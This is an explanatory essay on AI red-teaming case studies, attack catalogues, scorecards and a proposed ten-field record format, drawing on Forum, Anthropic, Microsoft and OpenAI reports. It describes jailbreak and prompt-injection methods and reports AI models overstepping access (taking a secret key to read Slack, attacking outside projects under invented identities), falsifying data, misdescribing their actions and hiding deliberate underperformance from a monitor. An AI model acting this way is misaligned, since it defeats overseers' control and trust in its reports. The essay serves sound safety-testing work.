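# AI red-teaming case studies and best-practice catalogues as a way to raise industry standards

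## Red teaming and the documents that describe it

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system. People or programs try to make the system produce harmful outputs, show dangerous capabilities or fail in other damaging ways, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before someone malicious finds them. AI developers took the name from computer security, where a red team imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences. Since 2023, developers, industry bodies and governments have published accounts of such tests and collections of recommended methods, hoping that other companies will test as thoroughly. It is still unclear whether this works, and it doesn't help that people use "red teaming" to mean different things.

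*What is Red Teaming?*, a paper released in October 2023 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" in search of "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". A harmful capability is something the model can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to, such as helping a novice through the hard parts of making a pathogen, while a harmful output is a single bad answer. The Forum does not explain "infrastructural threats", but it says testers look for flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in the model's text, so a plug-in with too much access to a company's files would presumably count.

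The US government adopted a broader definition the same month. In the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), AI red teaming covers any "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, including discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and "limitations". Dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this work "most often", so the definition also allows for other people and methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* notes that the definition extends beyond security and doesn't require an attack. Under this wording, a tester who asks a chatbot ordinary questions in Welsh and gets poor answers has red-teamed it, though a security professional would probably call that quality control.

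President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). His June 2026 order relies on voluntary testing and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The 2023 definition therefore no longer binds anyone, but the term is still loose. A company can truthfully claim to have red-teamed a model after an afternoon of asking it awkward questions or after six months of work with specialists.

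### One email assistant, tested four ways

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises the messages, drafts replies and can send them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Here the items might be 500 emails, some containing a hidden instruction, and the score is how often the assistant obeys those instructions. Everyone who runs the benchmark uses the same emails, so a buyer can compare the scores of rival products. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the consortium MLCommons, describes a benchmark for resistance to attack. However, a benchmark's items don't adapt to the defence, and a model trained on them will look safer than it is. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its items private to prevent this, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

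In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the service around the model, such as the login page, the stored passwords or the server that holds the mail. They may never type anything to the assistant. An auditor looks for evidence that the company meets a list of requirements, and can do this without attacking anything. For example, an auditor might check whether anyone tested the product before launch, who approved it, and whether the company deletes a customer's mail when the customer leaves.

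A red team starts with a goal, such as getting an AI assistant to forward a customer's invoices to a stranger, and tries different ways to reach it. If hiding the instruction in white text on a white background fails, the tester might put it in a calendar invitation, split it across three emails, or present it as a notice from the IT department. Because each attempt depends on how the last one went, red teams find failures that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark, and two teams that attack the same product can come back with different findings.

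The categories overlap in practice. Gray Swan gets the attacks for its tests from public red-teaming competitions, and the Forum treats a red team's discoveries as raw material for measurement at scale. A good attack found by hand can soon become a benchmark item.

The same assistant can illustrate the difference between the two attacks that come up most in this field. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might get the assistant to write a convincing phishing email by telling it that it is playing a con man in a novel. Besides role-play, Kumari's newspaper primer *Explained* (November 2026) lists coded language, odd spellings and Crescendo, a method named by Microsoft researchers in which a string of harmless questions gradually leads the model towards restricted material. Microsoft said that Crescendo could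 get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker might be the sender of an email, and the victim is the customer whose AI system reads it. Models vary widely in how well they resist these attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

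Figures like these are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, that succeed under a stated number of attempts and a stated rule for success. The number of attempts strongly affects the rate. A product that blocks 95% of single attempts could be called "95% secure", but if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes fifteen has a 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, chance of succeeding at least once.

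The testers first need a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, why and with what resources. For the invoices, the attacker could be a fraudster who wants payment details and can send emails but has no access to the account. If the attacker were instead a resentful employee with an administrator's password, the red team would have to plan a different exercise. The developer may then summarise the testers' findings in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its capabilities, the tests and the safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. OpenAI reported the results of its GPT-4 red teaming in a system card.

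### Who writes what, and for whom

A case study is a published account of one red-teaming exercise or programme, covering what the testers tested, how they tested it and what they found. The developer usually writes it, because the developer controls access to the model. Sometimes an outside organisation writes it after a third-party assessment, which is a test or review of the developer's system or claims by someone who doesn't work for the developer. The most obvious readers are safety staff at other companies, who want to know how to run the same exercise. Policymakers also read case studies, mostly for the findings.

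Catalogues of attacks or methods are for those same staff, but a catalogue collects many techniques and its maintainers keep adding to it. An entry on Crescendo, for instance, might explain the technique, give a sample conversation and list defences that have worked. Industry bodies, non-profits and government institutes usually maintain these catalogues, since no single company sees enough attacks to fill one.

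A formal standard is a text that a recognised standards body has agreed, usually through committees with members from companies, governments and universities. It is written for purchasers, auditors and regulators, who never attack a model themselves. They can cite it in a contract or a law, and compliance is voluntary until someone does. The word "standard" is also used for far less formal documents, and MLCommons applies it to version 0.5 of a benchmark. The Forum's scheme for grading jailbreaks is another borderline case. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scheme scores a jailbreak on what the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, and that it is modelled on CVSS, the scale security teams use to grade software flaws. An industry association proposed the scheme and no standards body has agreed it, so it is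 best treated as a candidate standard.

Scorecards rank companies, or their models, against one another. Outside researchers write them for customers, the press and probably the companies' executives. The research non-profit FAR.AI published one in July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across many requests) for either model for less than an estimated $14,000. Breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and breaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24.

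### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the companies promised "a public library of solutions to support industry best practices and standards" but did not define "solutions". For the first year, they planned a narrower public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks.

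The definition of red teaming came out three months later with four short case studies, one from each founder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* presented both as "a starting point" for sharing best practice across the industry. It also announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, chiefly to develop new evaluations and red-teaming techniques. The companies expected the money to "help raise safety and security standards".

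*Our mission* describes the Frontier Model Forum today as a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees, answers to a board of their representatives and does no lobbying. The Forum focuses on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Its mission statement no longer mentions a library. The Forum's first mandate is to "identify best practices and support standards development".

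By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had something like a library. Its *Publications* page listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from measuring training compute to security practices for AI agents. Judging by the titles, though, the Forum moved away from case studies almost immediately. *What is Red Teaming?* is the oldest brief listed and the only one with red teaming in its title, and nothing after it looks like a second set of cases. The later titles mention taxonomies, thresholds and "emerging practices", so those publications appear closer to catalogues.

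To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must also publicly disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models and show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. The disclosure requirement probably does some good among those six. But small developers can't join, and xAI, the maker of Grok, was not on the membership list of mid-2025, so the Forum's rules don't bind several of the companies that published practices are supposed to influence.

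### How publication is supposed to raise standards

In the expected sequence, a developer publishes an account of how it tested a model, and its peers copy the method. Customers and regulators see that such testing is possible and begin to ask every supplier for it. Eventually, a company that skips the test loses contracts or breaks a rule, and the practice has become a minimum standard. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, still reasons this way. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and adds that it does not seek to mandate anything.

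Publishing red-teaming results helps only if developers disclose what they actually found in usable detail, and they have reasons not to. A precise account of a successful attack can help others repeat it, and admitting that a safeguard failed can damage a company's reputation. Governments have pressed companies to publish anyway. Before hosting its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government encouraged developers to release their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists sharing safety practices as one of the document's purposes.

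Copying works only if peers have the staff and the will to repeat the work, and if a written account is enough to repeat it from. Anthropic's contribution to the Forum's 2023 paper called red teaming "presently more art than science", which casts doubt on the last condition. Safety policies, the documents in which developers set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them, are a better precedent. The first companies published theirs in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But sixteen companies had promised governments at the Seoul summit of May 2024 that they would publish such policies, and four more joined them afterwards, so it's hard to tell whether companies were imitating each other or responding to diplomatic pressure. A policy is also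 much easier to imitate than a testing programme.

Customers and regulators can only ask for good testing if they can recognise it, and at the moment they mostly can't. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is "no agreed way" to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how they compare across models. A purchasing officer who asks suppliers whether they red-team their products learns little, because they will all say yes. Scorecards are meant to supply the missing information, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that his company's tracker will start a "race to the top".

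A practice becomes a minimum only if companies face consequences for falling below it. Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as built entirely from defences that peer developers already run in production. Such a list would be redundant if companies reliably copied each other's defences. Yet FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300, and Google had by then spent three years in the Forum, so ignorance of its peers' practices is a weak explanation. This is one organisation's test of four models, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon has since done very well against prompt injection, which is a different attack. I still count this as evidence that a company can know about a defence and decide not to pay for it.

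Governments could penalize companies that fall short, but neither the US nor the UK currently proposes to. The US order of June 2026 and the British institute's plans both depend on companies' cooperation. California and the European Union have gone further. METR's comparison of safety policies cites relevant guidance in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

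## What developers' published case studies report

The four case studies that the Frontier Model Forum published in October 2023 are only a few hundred words each, and developers have long since replaced the models in them. The companies wrote much more about who did the testing and how they organised it than about what the testers found, which set a pattern that later accounts often followed.

### The Forum's four cases

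Microsoft's case starts in October 2022, when the company learned of GPT-4, a model OpenAI had not yet released. More than 20 Microsoft staff, including lawyers, engineers, policy specialists and security researchers, probed the model with no Microsoft safeguards in place. They wanted to find as many kinds of failure as possible before deciding which ones to examine more closely. They also gave a few national-security experts access to the model and interviewed them about the risks in their field.

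Bing Chat was the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4. As it neared completion, more than 50 staff attacked the chatbot, including its safeguards, in weekly rounds. In each round they tested the most important features and risks, wrote up the results and worked with the colleagues who measure and fix problems. They already had a list of risks from the raw model, and they still found new ones. Microsoft concluded that a developer has to test both the model and the product, which seems right, since a model without a search engine can't be misled by a web page. Microsoft doesn't name any of the risks found in the model or the product.

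From August 2022, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in about thirteen fields, from chemistry and nuclear risk to education and healthcare. It picked fields where earlier models had caused trouble or where users were showing more interest, and people with experience in them. The experts had access to early versions of GPT-4 and to versions with safeguards under development, so they could test the fixes as well as find the original faults. OpenAI says that it reduced the risk in many of the areas they identified and that some risks remained. The Forum refers readers to the GPT-4 system card for details.

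Google DeepMind used a language model as the attacker. It wrote test questions, a conversational version of DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and an automatic classifier flagged the questions that drew harmful answers. DeepMind also trained the attacking model on questions that had already worked, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, to make its questions more effective. The generated questions were at least about as good at provoking offensive replies as questions people had written for earlier research.

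The Forum says this project found about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, which is probably a mistake. The abstract of DeepMind's original paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, reports tens of thousands of offensive replies, and 500,000 looks more like the number of questions asked. Anyone who wants to use a case study as a benchmark should check the summary against the original paper.

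Anthropic's case concerns biological weapons and has the most careful method of the four. Before testing began, Anthropic and outside specialists agreed on the most important threat models, the obstacles that currently stop people from doing serious harm, and tasks that would show whether a model could help someone overcome them. Biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months testing the model. Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak it and gave them an interface without the monitoring that ordinary users face. Its staff then turned the experts' findings into tests they could rerun on later models.

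The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas they examined. Larger models did better. Anthropic warned that future models without safeguards could make it faster to misuse biology than it is with a search engine, perhaps within two or three years. It published no scores and didn't say which areas were worrying. The 150 hours of work over six months averaged about six hours a week, a modest effort for a risk that Anthropic described as a matter of national security.

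Another company could adopt Microsoft's weekly rounds, recruit experts as OpenAI did, or start from obstacles to harm as Anthropic did. But the Forum's paper alone doesn't give enough detail for that company to repeat any of the tests, or to tell whether its testers were finding more or fewer problems than those at the Forum's founding companies.

### Attacks that anyone can reuse

Anthropic had already published far more in 2022. Before releasing its assistant Claude, it asked crowdworkers to chat with its models and draw out offensive or otherwise harmful answers, then put all the attacks online. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact number as 38,961, which Anthropic's two-page summary, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, rounds to 40,000.

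The crowdworkers attacked four types of model in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two types used data from earlier red teaming. One produces several answers and keeps the least harmful, and the other is trained on human judgements of its answers, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both were generally harder to attack than the models that did not use such data. Models trained on human judgements also became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types changed little with size.

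These findings can help another developer choose which safety techniques to use. Developers can also test their own models by running the same attacks. But the collection is an imperfect guide to real danger. The people who made the attacks also rated how well they had worked. Anthropic let them choose what to attack, and Feffer and colleagues report that some of them, short of time, kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. A collection made this way will contain many insults and few serious attempts at anything that takes a week. It is also four years old and public, so a good score on it now may only mean that a developer trained on it.

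Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (June 2024) compares the methods the company uses, which are expert testing in particular fields, automated attacks by language models, tests of image input, and open-ended testing by crowds. For some harms, Anthropic relies on specialist organisations, such as Thorn for risks to children and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue for threats to elections. Anthropic also acknowledges a large gap, as most of its red teaming took place in English and from an American point of view. It made an early attempt to narrow this gap through a project with Singapore's media regulator in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay.

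The most practical part of the post describes how to turn a suspected risk into a test. Experts write down a threat and improvise ways to probe the model for it. As they learn which inputs work, they settle on a standard procedure. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on those inputs, which gives the developer an automated test to run on every new model. Anthropic had already done this for national-security and election risks. All four founders of the Forum described some version of this process in 2023, so they seem to have agreed on it early.

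Anthropic ended with five proposals for policymakers. It said governments should fund the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop technical standards for red teaming, and fund independent public bodies and non-profits that can test models alongside developers. They should help a market in professional red teaming to grow, with certificates for firms that follow shared standards. They should also encourage developers to open their systems to vetted outside testers, and to tie red teaming to stated conditions for building or releasing the next model. The proposals for public funding and certification suggest that Anthropic did not think its published methods were enough to bring competitors up to its own level. It also said that developers test for the same threat in different ways, which makes their systems hard to compare.

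### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft's next account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), covers a whole programme. It reports that the company's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. The paper draws eight lessons from this work and illustrates them with five short cases.

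They advise red teams to begin with the damage an attacker could do in a particular product and work backwards to the attack. The same model is far more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. The model's capabilities also affect which tests are useful. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, won't follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing for that weakness wastes time.

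Another lesson is that simple attacks usually suffice. Microsoft's testers tested an image-reading model that usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities. They got it to help just by writing the same requests on a picture. Academic researchers often study more complex attacks, which use a model's internal workings to calculate the input most likely to break it. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most companies don't give customers.

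The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the product write a script that ran those functions and sent out users' private data. Testers also found conventional security flaws, such as an outdated component in a video-processing service that let an attacker upload a malicious file and potentially reach internal systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, so a team that only tests chatbot prompts will miss many vulnerabilities.

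Two of their lessons concern which work to automate and which to leave to people. Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks and scores the replies, because it had too many products to test by hand. Automation also lets testers repeat an attack to estimate how often it works. But automated scoring is unreliable in specialist fields such as medicine, and people still have to judge, for example, whether a chatbot has responded acceptably to someone who talks of harming themselves. Even with human judges, harms such as bias are common but hard to measure, because people disagree about what counts and nobody can fully explain why a given prompt went wrong. In one case, testers asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender, and labelled the people in 50 images for each prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but not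 the totals.

The remaining lessons are that red teaming differs from benchmarking and that the work never ends. Microsoft's testers use repeated rounds of attack and repair to make breaking a system take more effort than it is worth, but they don't expect to make any system impossible to break. Microsoft used this process on its small Phi-3 models.

This is the best of the early accounts for someone who has to set up a red team. The advice is specific, the cases all use the same scheme to describe attacks, and the tool is free. It is much less useful for judging Microsoft. The five cases don't name the products, and only the one about the video service includes what Microsoft fixed. The red team finds problems, and separate product teams are responsible for fixing them. The paper gives no way to tell whether the more than 80 operations led to a dozen fixes or hundreds.

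### Six cases side by side

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had noticed the same gap a year earlier. They compared six exercises: the four in the Forum's paper, Anthropic's crowdworker study, and a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference where thousands of people attacked models from several companies.

The organisations published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises. Anthropic released its whole dataset, and some examples from the work on GPT-4 and Gopher are public. None of the organisations fully disclosed its costs. They usually reported what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts or computing. Feffer and colleagues point out that costs are much safer to publish than attacks, and that outside groups need cost figures to know whether they could afford a similar exercise. They include costs in a list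 of questions they would like every red team to answer.

Feffer and colleagues found that every exercise they reviewed turned up problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers instead proposed or applied fixes, often without giving specifics, and it was hard to tell whether the fixes were enough. Feffer and colleagues suggest one possible reason why no release was blocked, which is that a company's own testers may never recommend it because of conflicting interests, while outsiders might recommend it but have no power to enforce it. They say that treating red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

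That phrase is harsher than the six cases justify. The same researchers report that in each case red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the exercises did some good even if they never stopped a launch. Some of the six had no launch to stop, because Anthropic ran its crowdworker study purely as research and the visitors to DEF CON attacked models that were already on the market. The finding applies only to the few cases where a company was preparing a launch.

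The sample is also small. The researchers found it by searching for public reports and news stories, and they say it can't represent the full range of what companies do. Such a search will tend to miss cases where red teaming stopped a release, because a developer that quietly drops a model after a bad test has no product to launch and little reason to publish a case study. The lack of such cases in the public case studies therefore doesn't show that red teaming has never stopped a release.

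### What a 2026 system card adds

OpenAI now publishes much more than it contributed to the Forum's paper. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on 3 September 2026, gives numerical attack results, names outside testers, and includes some of the testers' doubts about their own findings.

To test Astra against jailbreaks, OpenAI used automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red, to write a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cyber attacks. It reports how often Astra refused these prompts, with margins of error. Half of them came from an attacker that was not used in training Astra, which reduces the risk that the model had only learned to resist a familiar attacker. Other attackers conversed with Astra and adapted to its answers. For these, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every attempt as the number of attempts rises.

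Astra beat OpenAI's earlier models in both kinds of test, but the fixed prompts exaggerate its advantage because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to beat those earlier models. The conversational tests are better evidence, because Astra still outperformed the earlier models when the attackers were quite different from those used in training. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra filters that protect the public service.

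Gray Swan tested Astra for prompt injection with 1,810 attacks from its competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A figure like that is useful to customers. The Forum's 2023 case study on GPT-4 contained no success rates.

The card also includes unflattering results from the AI Security Institute, which put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked unrelated outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and then offering them malicious code. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. No real system was involved, and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the setting might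 be fake, so the institute is unsure how far the results would apply to real work.

OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. In OpenAI's own rerun of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI describes some of Astra's cases, including one in which the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. But the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks of the kind it studied, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Forum's 2023 cases had no outside tester whose results could be compared with the developer's conclusion.

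Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in about half of its runs. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

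OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, whereas it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra hiding its abilities in this way, though it has seen Astra do so only under instruction. This problem hardly existed for the teams of 2023, and it affects every other number in the system card. Few companies would volunteer such an admission, and other developers will need to know about it when they design their own tests.

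OpenAI reports that Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology, where 36 expert virologists had averaged 22%. As a precaution, it therefore treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though it says laboratory studies with real people might change that judgement. Astra fell short of the expert threshold on another of the four tests. Anthropic's 2023 warning of two to three years was roughly right, and the repeatable measurements it hoped to build now exist, at least at OpenAI.

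Red-team results also led OpenAI to temporarily slow development of its Astra model. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system. Because of these results, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a level on its internal risk scale that none of its earlier models had reached in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model after strengthening its protections.

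Companies now also publish some of their reasoning for releasing a model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk of acting against its developers' intentions. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. This kind of argument saves work, but its reliability depends on how good the tests on the earlier model were.

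A long system card is harder to learn from than a short case study. OpenAI's system card for Astra runs to tens of thousands of words, and OpenAI keeps changing it. Within a month of publication, OpenAI had clarified its alignment claims, removed a chart that confused readers, and corrected health scores that a wrongly configured test had distorted. Making such corrections is good practice, but a small developer looking for steps it can take immediately would get more from Microsoft's eight lessons.

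### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Feffer and colleagues did not find this outcome in any of their six cases.

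Most public information about the tests comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports Jain's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. In some tests it described its own actions inaccurately, and in others it went beyond its task without checking back. According to Mint, it also used outside tools when that was unsafe.

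Jain also described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to give up when a task got hard. A more persistent model finishes more work but is presumably also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. Mint reports that the model was not involved in an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. The decision therefore seems to have rested on the model's own test results, though OpenAI made it in a month when its agents' behaviour was already under heavy scrutiny.

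According to Free Press Journal, Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report did not identify them. The press accounts from the end of September also omit how much worse it did, what score would have been good enough, and whether anyone was actively attacking the model when it misbehaved. They call the work "internal testing", which could mean red teaming or a set of routine tasks. A rival with a similar model on the way would learn that OpenAI was willing to delay a launch, but would not learn enough to run the same tests on its own model.

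## What a case study needs to record

A record format with the same fields for every exercise would make gaps like those in the GPT-6.1 Astra and Microsoft accounts obvious, but red teams have no such format in general use. Nine countries and the European Union wrote a guide to model testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing institutes. The guide does not cover red teaming.

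Two published lists cover most of what a case study format would need. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe each attack by its system, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that let the attack work, and its impact. The actor can be malicious or an ordinary customer who triggers a failure by accident. This scheme has no place for the budget or the release decision. The question bank from Feffer and colleagues covers the whole exercise, with questions for a team to answer before, during and after the test, but it has no layout for describing a single attack. Together, the two lists supply ten fields: system version and safeguards, threat model, success rule, team and access, time and budget, method, results, untested areas, fixes and retests, and the decision that the test informed.

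### Before the test

A case study should record the exact version of the system, its stage of development and the safeguards that were active. A developer may test an early model in March with no filters and release a different one in June with several. If the case study gives only the product's name, readers can't tell whether the failures affect the version they can buy. A low success rate for attacks on a filtered product is also little evidence of what happens once someone gets past the filter. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, therefore asks developers for a version close to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training. It then discloses which versions it had for each test.

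Readers need the threat model to know which attackers the results apply to. A test of the email assistant against an outside fraudster doesn't show how it would fare against a hostile employee. Feffer and colleagues also ask whether the team wanted a few illustrative flaws, a broad survey or an estimate of one particular risk, and why it chose that risk over others. In computer security, the red team and its host agree on the threat model, the scope and the reporting requirements before they start. AI red teams haven't shown the same commitment to agreeing on these in advance, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025).

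The success rule defines what counts as a successful attack. In the stolen-invoices case, testers could count an attack as successful when the assistant agrees to forward the file, when it drafts the email, or only when the email reaches the stranger. The same attacks could produce three very different success rates. The question bank also asks for a threshold of acceptable risk in advance, because a developer that has already seen the results can choose a threshold its model passes.

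Readers need to know who the testers were to interpret a clean result, which may mean that the system is safe or that the testers didn't know where to look. The record should state how many testers there were, what they knew, how many of them worked for the developer and how it chose them. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting evaluations of AI systems, adds their pay and any conflicts of interest. The same field should describe the testers' access, because a tester who can only type into the public product may miss weaknesses that show up when the safeguards are off.

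### During the test

The time and money spent on a test show how hard the testers tried. In the six cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers and conference visitors spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two other exercises ran for six or seven months. One question in the question bank is whether the testers' resources match those of the attacker they imitated. A criminal gang may spend weeks attacking a bank's chatbot, so the bank shouldn't be much reassured if testers fail to break it in an afternoon.

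The method field should give enough detail for another team to repeat the attack, including the instructions the testers received. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them to name different harms with different degrees of precision, and gave the 45 resulting versions to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models.

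Success rates changed with the wording of the instructions, although the attacker and its way of refining attacks stayed the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined it. Very general and very specific requests both had higher success rates than those in between. The researchers conclude that nobody can interpret results published without the instructions. This seems too strong, because a working attack reveals a weakness whatever the tester was told, but it is a fair warning about comparing success rates. The attackers were language models, so the effect on human testers may be larger or smaller.

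### After the test

Results should include how many attacks were attempted, how many succeeded, and how many tries each attack allowed, since the number of tries can greatly change the success rate. Readers can use these counts to work out how much of a result could be luck. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range that would probably contain its score on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

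If a case study doesn't mention child safety, readers can't tell whether the product passed or was never tested for it. Feffer and colleagues want reports to name the significant risk areas that the team knew it hadn't probed, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it admitted that it had tested mostly in English. *Audit Cards* also has an entry for obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which a result no longer applies. If a developer updates its chatbot every month, a result could stop applying within weeks.

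The question bank covers who is responsible for each fix, how they will check that it works and who holds them to account. The check matters because a developer can block the testers' exact sentences while the same attack still works in slightly different words. A retest should therefore let the testers vary the attack. The field on fixes may be the hardest to fill in on time, because where separate product teams make the fixes, as at Microsoft, the red team will often finish its case study first. A dated update would solve this.

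The last field records whether the developer released the system, delayed it, restricted it or carried on as planned, and what result would have changed that decision. Without this, readers can't tell whether the test influenced the launch or was a formality.

### Microsoft's image case in this format

The table puts Microsoft's test of an image-reading model (a vision-language model) into the ten fields.

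| Field | What the case contains |
|---|---|
| System version and safeguards | An unnamed vision-language model; no version or list of safeguards |
| Threat model | A hostile user who wants content that could help with illegal activities |
| Success rule | Missing |
| Team and access | Microsoft's AI red team, working through the model's programming interface; no team size or expertise |
| Time and budget | Missing |
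| Method | Malicious instructions placed in an image; "a variety of techniques" tried beforehand, without names |
| Results | Weakness: insufficient safety training. Impact: illegal content. The model "usually refused" typed requests and "often complied" with those in images; no attempts or rate |
| Untested areas | Missing |
| Fixes and retests | Missing |
| Decision | Missing |

A developer of a similar model can learn from Microsoft's scheme who might use the attack, what to try and what harm could follow, and could probably run a version of the test the same day. But the developer could not tell whether its own model did better or worse than Microsoft's.

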